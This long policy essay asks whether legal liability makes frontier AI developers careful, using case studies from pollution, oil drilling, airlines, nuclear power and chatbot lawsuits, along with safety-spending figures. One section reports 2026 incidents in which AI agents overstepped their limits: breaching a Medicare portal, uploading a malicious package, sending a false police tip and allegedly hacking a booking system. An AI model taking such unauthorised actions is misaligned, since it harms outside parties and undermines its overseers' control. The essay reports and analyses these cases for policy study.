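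The essay stresses that Anthropic was worth more at each step. In the month it dropped the pause commitment, the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing fits the idea that a company with more to gain loses more by waiting, but it doesn't prove that competition caused the change. Anthropic might also have found its old thresholds too hard to measure.

Anthropic's later statements point more directly to competition. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, another online essay, describes a June 2026 report for the company in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world should keep the option of slowing AI development, but said that Anthropic would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the October registration statement. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company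 whatever its rivals do, but it will slow down only if they do. The same essay also describes a model whose release Anthropic limited because it considered the model too dangerous for the public, though an unauthorised group gained access through a contractor on the day of the announcement.

Mowshowitz also takes the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to build better ones. Yet Nolan quotes a warning in the same document that misbehaving models could undermine the company's research, including its safety research, and introduce weaknesses into future models. Anthropic therefore seems to think it must use a dangerous method to stay competitive. Mowshowitz thinks the company understates how much it would give up for safety, which would be natural in a document meant to sell shares.

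The delay calculation suggests why a developer might refuse to wait alone but agree to wait with others. If all five leading developers held back their next models for three months, none would lose customers to another, and the $22 billion cost would disappear. The developer would also gain from its rivals' extra testing. If a rival's catastrophe would cost the developer a quarter of its value, and each of the four rivals lowered its own risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the developer's expected losses would fall by another $2.2 billion. In total, its owners would avoid $4.4 billion of expected losses by giving up between $0.6 billion and $5.2 billion of profit.

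Liability could plausibly change a decision that close, whereas it would be unlikely to outweigh the $22 billion. But the developers would need a way to check that everyone was waiting, and they would have to avoid breaking antitrust law. They would also need every close competitor to join, because one that stayed out could take customers from the rest.

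## Whether liability has changed what companies do

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can measure how well the threat of liability prevents one. Other dangerous industries have had thousands of accidents, and in a few of them a new law changed how much companies stood to lose while little else changed. Economists have used these cases to test whether companies take less care when somebody else will bear the losses.

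### A ruling that protected parent companies

Under the Superfund law of 1980, the American government can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites, even sites that closed long ago. The average cleanup costs $43 million. That can bankrupt the subsidiary responsible, so it matters whether the parent company has to pay the rest. Until 1998, courts in some regions made a parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it could have controlled it. Courts elsewhere made it pay only if it had abused the legal separation between the two companies. The Supreme Court then rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, so a parent had to pay only if it had abused the separation or had run the polluting site itself.

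Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions where the law had always been narrow. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They didn't produce more or hire more people, but they made 15% to 17% fewer of the equipment and process changes that reduce pollution.

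The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries with weak finances, whose parents had been most likely to have to pay. It also came from parents close to financial distress, and from companies whose executives earned more when the share price swung widely. Investors seem to have understood what was at stake, since shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time of the oral arguments.

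This is probably the best evidence that liability affects care. News coverage and federal waste rules applied in both groups of regions, so they can't easily explain the difference. The effect looks small beside the tenfold changes in the running example, but the ruling relieved only some parent companies, and only of the part of the bill their subsidiaries couldn't pay. The study's weaknesses are that companies report their own emissions and that the government may have lost interest in pursuing nearly insolvent subsidiaries. Still, the result gives reason to worry that a large technology company would take less care if it moved its riskiest AI training into a thinly funded subsidiary.

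### Bonds for Texas oil producers

A 2001 Texas law made oil and gas producers bear more of their risk by requiring each one to post a bond. Nearly all of them paid an insurer to guarantee money to the state if they left pollution behind. If the state claimed on the bond, the insurer could demand the money back from the producer. A $25,000 bond was enough for up to ten wells. A producer with five wells might pay $330 a year for it if the insurer considered the producer safe, and $2,475 if the insurer considered it risky.

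Each producer had to comply when its licence came up for renewal during 2002. Renewal dates depended on when a company had first applied, so the law began to apply to otherwise similar companies at different times. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, used these differences in timing to study all 17,672 companies that produced oil or gas in Texas between 1990 and 2010. About 6% of producers left the industry as soon as the law applied to them, on top of the 9% that would normally have left that year. There was no such effect among the largest fifth of companies. The companies that left had broken 42% more environmental rules per well than those that stayed. Among the smallest 80% of producers, those that stayed cut their oil output by about 4%, but their gas output didn't change.

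Environmental damage fell too.

| Outcome | Change after the law | Change after allowing for existing trends |
|---|---|---|
| Departing producers that left wells unplugged | −56% | −51% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per well | −14% | −19% |
| Blowouts, per well being drilled | −44% | −67% |

These figures are weaker evidence than those on departures, because they compare the whole state before and after the law. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the published version of the study, again found large environmental improvements among small firms. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations after the law, while large drillers barely changed. This is expected if the bond was responsible, since large drillers could already pay for most of the damage they did.

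The fall in blowouts is harder to attribute to the bond. The small companies that produced a fifth of the state's output had about 40% of its blowouts, so preventing all of those would have cut the total by about 40%, which is less than either estimate. A bad blowout can also cost tens of millions of dollars, so a $25,000 bond added little to what a company could lose from one. Something besides the bond probably helped, although the lack of a similar sudden drop in Louisiana is evidence against a national cause.

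The bond seems to have worked largely by pushing out the companies most likely to leave damage behind. Before the law, Texas could not collect 68% of the penalties it imposed, usually because the company had no money left. Insurers could identify the riskier producers because the state kept detailed records of each one's violations. Proposals for compulsory AI insurance depend on insurers identifying the riskier developers in the same way, but from far fewer records.

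### Small companies and slow harms

A company can also avoid liability by getting someone else to do the dangerous work. If the work can cause disease many years later, a large company can hand it to a small one, which may have closed by the time its workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, used statistical comparisons across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability was becoming stricter, and linked the change to more small firms entering risky industries.

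Small firms could also have multiplied for an innocent reason, as Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, showed. In one example, an accident at a firm that makes y units does harm of

b + βy²,

where b is the harm a tiny firm would do and β is how steeply the harm grows with size. The most economical size for a firm is then √(b/β). If stricter liability makes a firm pay for four times as much of the harm that grows with size, the best size halves. The industry may then have more firms, each of them smaller and safer than before, even though all of them can pay in full. So the arrival of small firms doesn't prove that anyone was dodging liability.

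Accidents are better evidence than the number of firms. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin, compared American states, which adopted strict liability for toxic pollution at different times. It found that strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe, but only when the analysis accounted for the possibility that a state's pollution had influenced its choice of law. Boomhower notes that strict liability didn't have this effect on the smallest firms. They may have specialised in riskier processes because they had little to lose.

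Asbestos shows how late liability can come when a harm is slow to appear. Safer substitutes existed for many uses by the 1930s, yet American consumption of asbestos grew from 100,000 metric tons in 1932 to a peak of 750,000 in 1974. It then fell to about 25,000 by 1994. A federal appeals court upheld a landmark verdict for an asbestos worker in 1973, but new workplace and environmental rules were introduced in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the fall lawsuits caused.

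### Airline profits and accidents

The money a company has can matter as much for safety as what it stands to lose. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was strongest for smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect.

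The link between profits and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that the link exists simply because some airlines have managers who are good at both. But Brigham Young University reported that a later study by its researcher Madsen, covering 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, found them safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. The danger was greatest for airlines close to their profit target, perhaps because their managers trim safety spending to reach it.

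Neither study tests liability directly, because the law was much the same for profitable and unprofitable airlines. But both support the idea that the survival motive can work against safety when money is tight, as the studies of pollution and cash flow also suggested. Passengers, insurers and a regulator watch airlines' safety closely. If finances still affect accidents despite that scrutiny, they probably affect safety at least as much at AI developers, whose safety work is much harder for outsiders to inspect.

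### A rich company with everything at stake

In April 2010, a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an 87-day oil spill. BP, which was in charge of the well, was worth about $180 billion and could pay for the damage. Federal law capped one part of its liability at $75 million, but the cap didn't cover cleanup costs or gross negligence, and BP waived it. By 2018 the company estimated the total cost at about $65 billion.

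A single accident doesn't prove that liability failed, because some risk remains even when a company takes the right amount of care. But BP took too little care. In 2014 a federal judge found the company grossly negligent and assigned it 67% of the blame. Most of the rest went to Transocean, which owned the rig.

One decision shows how little the threat of liability influenced the people on the job. On the day of the blowout, BP sent home a crew that could have tested the cement sealing the well. The test would have cost about $128,000 and taken up to 12 hours on a rig that cost roughly $1 million a day, so skipping it saved BP up to about $0.6 million. Against a possible loss of $65 billion, that saving was worthwhile only if skipping the test raised the chance of a blowout by less than about 1 in 100,000. The test might not have revealed the problem, but the managers probably never weighed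 the saving against the added risk. The well was weeks behind schedule and far over budget, and they believed the cement was sound.

In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, and the company set aside well over a billion dollars for claims. In 2009 American workplace regulators proposed a record $87 million fine because they thought BP had failed to fix hazards there as promised. If paying so much for the explosion didn't make BP careful, the problem was more likely how the company was run, and the threat of greater liability might not have fixed that.

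The whole industry was also badly prepared for a deep-water blowout, which is why the well flowed for so long. BP could pay for a disaster, so the argument about shipowners without lifeboats doesn't explain the poor preparation. Afterwards BP set up a central safety division with the power to stop work and tied its bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 to safety. Four rivals agreed to spend $1 billion on equipment to contain future spills. They owed BP's victims nothing, but the government had halted deep-water drilling, and it soon began asking companies to show that they could contain a blowout before they drilled again. The rivals faced a much more immediate threat of losing access to the Gulf than of being sued.

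### Nuclear power under a cap

American nuclear operators have faced far less potential liability to victims than BP did. In the 1950s, private insurers wouldn't provide enough cover for a reactor accident, and companies wouldn't build reactors without it, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act limits what the industry can owe after an accident. At first, the money was to come from $60 million of private insurance and another $500 million promised by the government. Operators later replaced the government as the second source.

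Today each nuclear plant carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any further losses.

Suppose a company with a single reactor caused $100 billion of harm. Victims would receive about $16 billion, but the company itself would contribute only $166 million to the pool, less than 0.2% of the harm. Liability alone would give it hardly any reason to prevent the accident. No American reactor accident has come close to using up the pool. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs.

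The owner's other losses were much larger. Cleaning up the damaged reactor, which had been in commercial operation for only three months, cost about $1 billion. The cap didn't protect the owner from losing its own plant, and government inspectors could close its other one. These pressures and the inspections that the industry organised after the accident probably explain the industry's later record better than liability does. But no similar group of American reactors has operated without the cap, so nobody can say how much safer full liability would have made the plants.

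The closest comparison is Japan, which made reactor operators liable without limit. Tokyo Electric Power still failed to protect its Fukushima plant against the 2011 tsunami. The company had to carry only ¥120 billion of cover (about $1.5 billion at the time), while the government's 2016 estimate of the total cost was ¥21.5 trillion. The state then provided the money to keep the company in business. Unlimited liability meant little when the harm far exceeded the operator's resources and the country needed the operator's electricity. Comparing two countries with different earthquake risks and regulators can't settle whether removing a liability cap is enough to make operators take adequate precautions, but it doesn't support that idea.

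### Lawsuits over chatbots and young users

The clearest test of liability in AI so far concerns chatbots and suicide. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of the characters. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, the teenager who died after using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI.

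| Date | Pressure on the companies | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces stricter filters for minors, a notice after an hour of use and clearer reminders that characters aren't real |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue on December 9 | Character.AI describes a separate model for teenagers on December 12 and promises parental controls |
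| August and September 2025 | The Raines sue on August 26, and the Federal Trade Commission demands information from both companies on September 11 | OpenAI announces parental controls on September 2 and releases them on September 29 |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and on October 28 two senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI announces on October 29 that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 |
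| November 2025 to January 2026 | Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI on November 6 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages so that it can restrict what teenagers see |

The companies acted soon after people sued them, but some of the work must have started earlier, because a separate model for teenagers takes more than three days to build. A lawsuit may have made the companies finish or announce changes they were already considering. The table lists what the companies changed. It is harder to establish whether fewer young people came to harm.

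#### Publicity and regulators

Companies have made similar changes in response to bad publicity alone, without being sued. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days after users complained that it made ChatGPT flatter them and agree with almost anything. In August 2025, Meta tightened its rules for chatbots that talk to teenagers after Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed "sensual" conversations with children.

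Character.AI took its most costly step, shutting young people out of its main service, a year after the first lawsuit but only a day after the senators' proposal. Its announcement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. That isn't conclusive, because a company defending itself in court has reason not to credit the plaintiffs, but the timing also suggests that pressure from lawmakers and regulators mattered more than the lawsuits.

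The damages at stake were also small for OpenAI. Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. If OpenAI lost all of them and paid $10 million in each, it would owe $120 million, or 0.04% of its 2025 valuation of $300 billion. Punitive damages could raise this substantially, but OpenAI probably feared bad publicity, and the laws it might lead to, more than the damages.

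The lawsuits still mattered, because they produced many of the headlines. The complaints quoted the children's conversations with the chatbots at length, and Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified before the Senate in September 2025. In Garcia's case, a judge refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of the claims, which showed other families and their lawyers that such cases could go forward. Lawsuits, publicity and regulation strengthened one another, and no one can say precisely how much each contributed. Comparing companies doesn't help much either, since Meta made similar changes for a different reason.

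Competition, however, pushed OpenAI toward less caution. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company would relax many of ChatGPT's restrictions for adults because it now had better tools for dealing with mental health problems. OpenAI kept the parental controls, but it was clearly willing to put other goals ahead of caution in some cases.

### What Character.AI's bankruptcy shows

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Lawsuits were only one of its troubles. It had lost its founders to Google two years earlier and had closed its main service to the young people who had helped make it popular. In January 2026, the company and Google had also agreed to settle with several of the families that sued, on undisclosed terms. People who trust liability expect that lawsuits can ruin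 an AI company, but this bankruptcy may not be clear evidence of that.

The bankruptcy is weaker evidence about deterrence than it seems, because many of the people with the most at stake had already been paid. In August 2024, Google hired the founders and licensed the company's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, much of which went to buying out shareholders. That was six months after Sewell Setzer's death and two months before his mother sued. Early investors therefore made money on a product that later led to a series of lawsuits. The threat of bankruptcy deters only owners who expect to still own the company if it fails, and founders in the AI industry can leave quickly with a fortune.

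Victims with unpaid claims may get little. Character.AI (2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, reported a winning bid of just over $32 million, which still needed the court's approval in early December. At $10 million per life, that would cover three deaths, and only if nothing went to lawyers, lenders or other claimants. Families who also settled with Google are in a better position, since Google can pay what it promised.

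The service is due to continue under its new owner. A buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the business free of most earlier claims, so a bankruptcy can remove the debt to victims and leave the product running. The buyer would still be liable for any harm it caused.

The sale also created a conflict between protecting users' privacy and compensating people with claims. *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (TechSpot, 2026) describes the states' objection to selling private conversations. Character.AI said the buyer would receive user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Protecting those records was surely right, but a buyer will probably pay less for the business without them, which leaves less money for people with claims.

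Character.AI's case shows that a company's value can disappear long before its victims are paid. But Character.AI was small compared with the frontier developers, so its case isn't evidence of what would happen to a company with Anthropic's cash.

### When AI agents entered other people's systems

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into other people's computer systems. Most of the known harm was slight, and none of the affected organisations appears to have sued by early December. The developers changed some of their practices anyway, which makes these cases a useful contrast with the chatbot deaths.

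In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government wasn't told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. More than a dozen American state attorneys general also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about another incident, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios. Officials often make such a request before an investigation, which can lead to a state lawsuit even if no victim wants to sue.

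Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between July and September. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that their surroundings were simulated, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The company then reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. One model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

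Suspending access was a real sacrifice, because tests without the internet are less realistic. Damages can't explain the decision, since a false tip that the police ignored causes almost no loss that a court could put a dollar value on. Axios describes an even smaller case from Australia, in which a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Nobody would sue over a missed class, but an agent that does this might also do something much worse.

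Weil's proposed punitive damages for near misses would target incidents like these, but they aren't the law. The companies instead faced angry governments, bad publicity and the prospect of new rules. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies' own alarm at what their models had done may have mattered too.

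Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so fear of investor lawsuits may have encouraged it to be open, though this is only a guess about its motives. If so, the threat came from future shareholders, who might have lost far more money from a hidden problem than the website owners did from the problem itself.

### From common accidents to rare ones

Most of this evidence comes from harms that happen often, because rare harms provide too little data. Rose had 726 yearly records of airlines, containing almost a thousand accidents, but only about 120 of those were fatal, which was too few to measure the effect on fatal accidents precisely. AI catastrophes would provide far less data. Suppose better liability law cut each developer's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.05%. If five developers operated for 20 years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be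 95% under the better law and 61% under the worse one. Two decades without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the law was working.

Experience may not warn a company about rare accidents. BP's managers had years of experience with wells that didn't blow out, which may have made them more confident and less careful. AI developers are likely to have the same kind of experience until the first catastrophe happens.

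The chatbot deaths were unusually easy to trace because the families had the conversations and knew which company had made the chatbot. The people who died were also the company's customers, and Trout argues that market pressure protects customers better than outsiders. Victims of an engineered epidemic would have none of these advantages.

The Texas results carry over better to AI companies. Small drillers changed their behavior because the law required bonds for damage they couldn't pay for themselves, while large drillers, which could already pay, hardly changed. Like a large driller, Anthropic could now pay for a $20 billion accident, so more liability of that size would probably make little difference to it. Like a small driller, it couldn't pay for a $20 trillion catastrophe, but no insurer could issue a bond that large.

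The parental controls and age checks that followed the chatbot lawsuits may save lives, but they won't stop anyone from making a pathogen or prevent a model from escaping human control. Cutting test models off from the internet might help prevent such catastrophes, and Anthropic did that without a lawsuit.

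## What frontier developers spend on safety

If owners fear that a catastrophe would ruin them, their safety budgets should partly reflect that fear, but no frontier developer appears to publish a full safety budget. American public companies have to report what they spend on research and development, but only as a single total. Alphabet reported $49 billion for 2024 and Meta $44 billion. Those totals include spending on self-driving cars and virtual-reality headsets, and they don't show how much either company spent on safety.

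Epoch AI, a research organisation, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. The estimate includes $4.1 billion for computing used in research and training, $2.7 billion for computing used to serve customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else. Each of these amounts probably includes some safety work, but the breakdown doesn't show how much.

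Companies also mean different things by safety. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that Meta had spent more than $20 billion on "safety and security" since 2016 and had about 40,000 people working on it. Most of them were dealing with harmful posts and fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram, which has little to do with whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen. Even spending on AI models is hard to classify. Training a model on human feedback makes it less likely to help criminals but also more pleasant to use, so one company might count the cost as safety and another as product development.

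### Money, people, computers and time

A company can have a large safety staff and give it little computing power. Safety research usually needs less computing than training does. To find out whether a finished model will help design a weapon, researchers only have to run it, whereas training a new model can occupy a data centre for months. Safety researchers could therefore make up a fifth of a company's research staff and use a twentieth of its chips without being neglected. But a low share of the chips could also mean that managers turned down their requests for more, and an outsider can't tell which from the share alone.

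Delay may cost more than any of this, as the three-month example showed, but it appears in no safety budget. An outsider would also need to know who chose the delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, after a preview limited to "trusted partners". *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the American government had asked for the limited preview so it could assess the model's abilities. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their abilities in cyberattacks. These were real precautions, but they don't show whether either company feared being sued.

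### Anthropic's 6%

The most specific figure for any frontier developer comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that safety work used about 6% of the company's computing for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20. Anthropic put research driven by AI systems at about 12% of the same total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two shares may overlap, since an AI agent running a safety experiment could count toward both.

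The 6% is a share of research computing only, so it excludes the computing used to serve customers. By Epoch AI's figures, research took about 60% of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025. If that was still true in July, safety research used about 3.6% of all the company's computing. The 6% probably also excludes the small models that screen customers' requests for misuse, because they run as part of serving customers. These models may well do more than safety research to stop criminals this year.

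Converting the share into dollars takes some guesswork. Six percent of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025 is about $250 million. The 2026 figure is probably several times higher because the company has grown so fast. Neither figure includes salaries.

A single week's figure can also mislead. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research computing in a week, 6 of them for safety and 50 for a large training run. If the run ends and its chips sit idle the next week, safety's share of the computing used rises from 6% to 12% with no increase in safety work. Anthropic may have picked a typical week, but a year of weekly figures would show whether it did.

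Still, there is some reason to believe the number, since a company that wanted to impress the public would presumably have looked for a bigger one. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators inside the company monitor such measurements. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

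Anthropic adds that it would expect its numbers to change if companies coordinated on the pace of development. It doesn't say there whether the 6% would rise or fall, but the obvious reading is that it would rise. If so, the share partly reflects how much Anthropic thinks it can devote to safety while its rivals are racing.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

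Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI appears never to have published its own figure for what the team received.

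OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, later wrote that its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If "secured" meant the capacity OpenAI was running in 2023, the team's 20% share was 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of capacity two years later. The share would have been higher if "secured" included computers on order. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given the team a smaller share of its computing than Anthropic seems to give safety research now.

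American liability law hardly changed between OpenAI's promise and the team's end, and by then the company had more to lose in a catastrophe because investors valued it much more highly. If the survival motive alone had decided the matter, its safety work should have got more computing power. Competition for chips inside the company seems a better explanation of why it didn't, though disagreements among OpenAI's leaders may also have contributed.

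### Scraps from the other developers

For the rest, only isolated figures are available, and most are old. The table shows whether the company disclosed each figure, someone else reported it, or it is an estimate.

| Developer | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6% of research computing in one week of July 2026 | Disclosed (its own estimate) |
| Anthropic | About $250 million of computing, if the same share applied in 2025 | Estimated |
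| OpenAI | About 16 people on the long-term safety of advanced AI in August 2024, down from about 30 | Reported |
| OpenAI | $10 million in grants for outside safety research, announced in December 2023 | Disclosed |
| OpenAI's foundation | $25 billion for curing diseases and for resilience against AI's risks, announced in 2025 without a split | Disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | A main safety team that grew by 39% in 2023 and 37% in the first part of 2024 | Disclosed |
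| Meta | Over $20 billion since 2016, mostly for its social networks | Disclosed |
| SpaceXAI | Two or three safety staff at xAI, as it then was, for most of 2025 | Reported |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, gave Fortune the OpenAI staff count, which leaves out people who worked on everyday misuse. The Washington Post reported the xAI figure. DeepMind's growth rates mean little without the size of the team. OpenAI's $10 million in grants is equal to about 0.2% of what the company spent on research and development in 2024.

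The companies can't be ranked from this table because a few long-term safety researchers, a week of chips and a decade of content moderation have no common unit. Only one comparison seems fairly reliable, that xAI had far fewer safety staff than OpenAI, and it relies on unnamed sources and figures from two different years.

Some people have counted publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online post, used an AI model to sort the companies' published research into safety and other work. Readers soon noticed that the count missed posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment site, and that Google DeepMind's safety share is lower because it publishes a great deal of science unrelated to its chatbots. All the companies also keep secret most of their work on making language models more capable, so safety will be a larger part of what they publish than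 of what they do.

### Safety ratings

The best-known safety ratings are in the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the strict liability bill described earlier. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta each a D. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that Anthropic ranked first in five of the six areas, although the experts criticised its "questionable military engagements". AFP (2026), in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, reports that the industry failed on existential threats, the dangers that matter most here.

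Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered what was apparently the same review and reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. That would be hard to explain if the threat of ruin alone were enough to make companies careful, because their models were becoming more dangerous and the companies were becoming more valuable, so they had more to lose. A defender of liability could answer that a company may drop a promise but keep the precaution, so that plaintiffs can't hold it to a written standard it might later fail to meet. This is quite plausible for some of the promises, but it doesn't explain why the experts found so little planning for the worst dangers.

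The index isn't a proxy for spending, because it covers things like transparency, governance and published frameworks, and a company can write an excellent framework cheaply. Anthropic's top rating also came a few weeks before the company disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the company's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate, which is compatible with its being the best of nine companies.

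### Whether 6% is enough

A share of computing can't show whether a company takes enough care. In the running example, the chance of a catastrophe falls along a known curve. More generally, write p₀ for the chance if the company spends nothing on care, s for how slowly spending reduces it, and H for the harm, with money in billions of dollars. The curve is

p(x) = p₀·exp(−x/s),

and the right amount of spending is

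x = s·ln(p₀H/s),

or nothing at all if p₀H is smaller than s. The example used p₀ = 1%, s = 0.5 and H = 1,000, and the answer was $1.5 billion. The next table keeps the trillion-dollar harm and changes the other two numbers.

| Chance of catastrophe with no care | Spending that halves the chance | Right amount to spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $350 million | $1.5 billion |
| 0.1% | $350 million | $350 million |
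| 0.01% | $350 million | Nothing |
| 1% | $35 million | $260 million |
| 1% | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 1% | $14 billion | Nothing |

If the danger of a catastrophe is 1% and it takes $350 million to halve it, a company that spends $250 million on care is spending a sixth of what it should. If it takes $35 million to halve the same danger, the company is spending almost exactly the right amount. If the danger is only 0.01%, it is wasting money. Nobody outside the companies has good estimates of the initial danger (p₀) or of how much spending it takes to reduce it (s) for a frontier model, and the people inside probably don't either.

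The last line of the table shows most clearly why it is hard to judge a company by its safety budget. When safety is very expensive, the right budget is zero, yet an expected loss of $10 billion remains. The company should then ask whether to release the model at all, but its safety spending would not reveal that.

#### An attempt to estimate what more would buy

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, tries to fill part of this gap with a model. During a period of very rapid progress, a developer divides a growing supply of computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces later danger. A regulator wants to minimize total risk while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed.

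A developer can take extra computing for safety from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives but also exposes the world to the risk at each capability level for longer. Which choice harms customers less depends on how much better their service will be once the period ends. If it will be much better, customers lose more from the delay than from giving up some computing now.

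In Gan's main case, shifting computing from customers to safety work early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The model adds up risk over time, and the extra safety work removes roughly half of that total in each case. But Gan assumed the starting figures, and the halving depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is, which there is no data yet to check.

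If Gan's lower case were nevertheless right for a developer worth $2.2 trillion, cutting the chance of ruin by 11 percentage points would be worth about $240 billion to its owners, even without legal liability. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion at an annual rate, so its owners would gain by giving up three years of revenue for that reduction in risk, but they plainly aren't behaving that way.

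One explanation is that developers think the danger is much smaller, though Amodei's reported estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that humanity is destroyed is about as high as Gan's lower case. They may also doubt that more computing would improve safety that much. A third explanation, which best fits what Anthropic says about pausing, is that much of the danger comes from other companies' models. A developer that left its customers short of computing might lose them to a rival and still be ruined by a catastrophe the rival caused.

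#### Borrowed benchmarks

Without estimates like these, some proposals use round numbers. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, proposes that developers commit a quarter of their computing to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The best public models now score about 174. The post bases its figure on nuclear plants, where safety accounts for about 20% to 30% of construction costs at the low end.

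The score of 205 comes from comparing damage. Chernobyl cost about $700 billion, and the post estimates that the worst AI attack so far, which happened when the best model scored 169, cost $3 billion to $6 billion. The gap is about seven doublings, so if each doubling of danger takes five points, models will be as dangerous as Chernobyl at around 205. The post acknowledges that this is heavily simplified. A larger problem is that the cost of a reactor's concrete and cooling systems can't be used to estimate how much more computing would reduce the risk from an AI model. The post calls 25% obviously not enough and proposes it as a step that companies might accept.

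### Why companies spend what they do

Even a perfectly accurate figure for a company's safety spending wouldn't show why the company spent the money. It might spend the same $1.5 billion because its owners fear ruin, because a court would require it, because its customers insist on it, or because its founder believes it is right.

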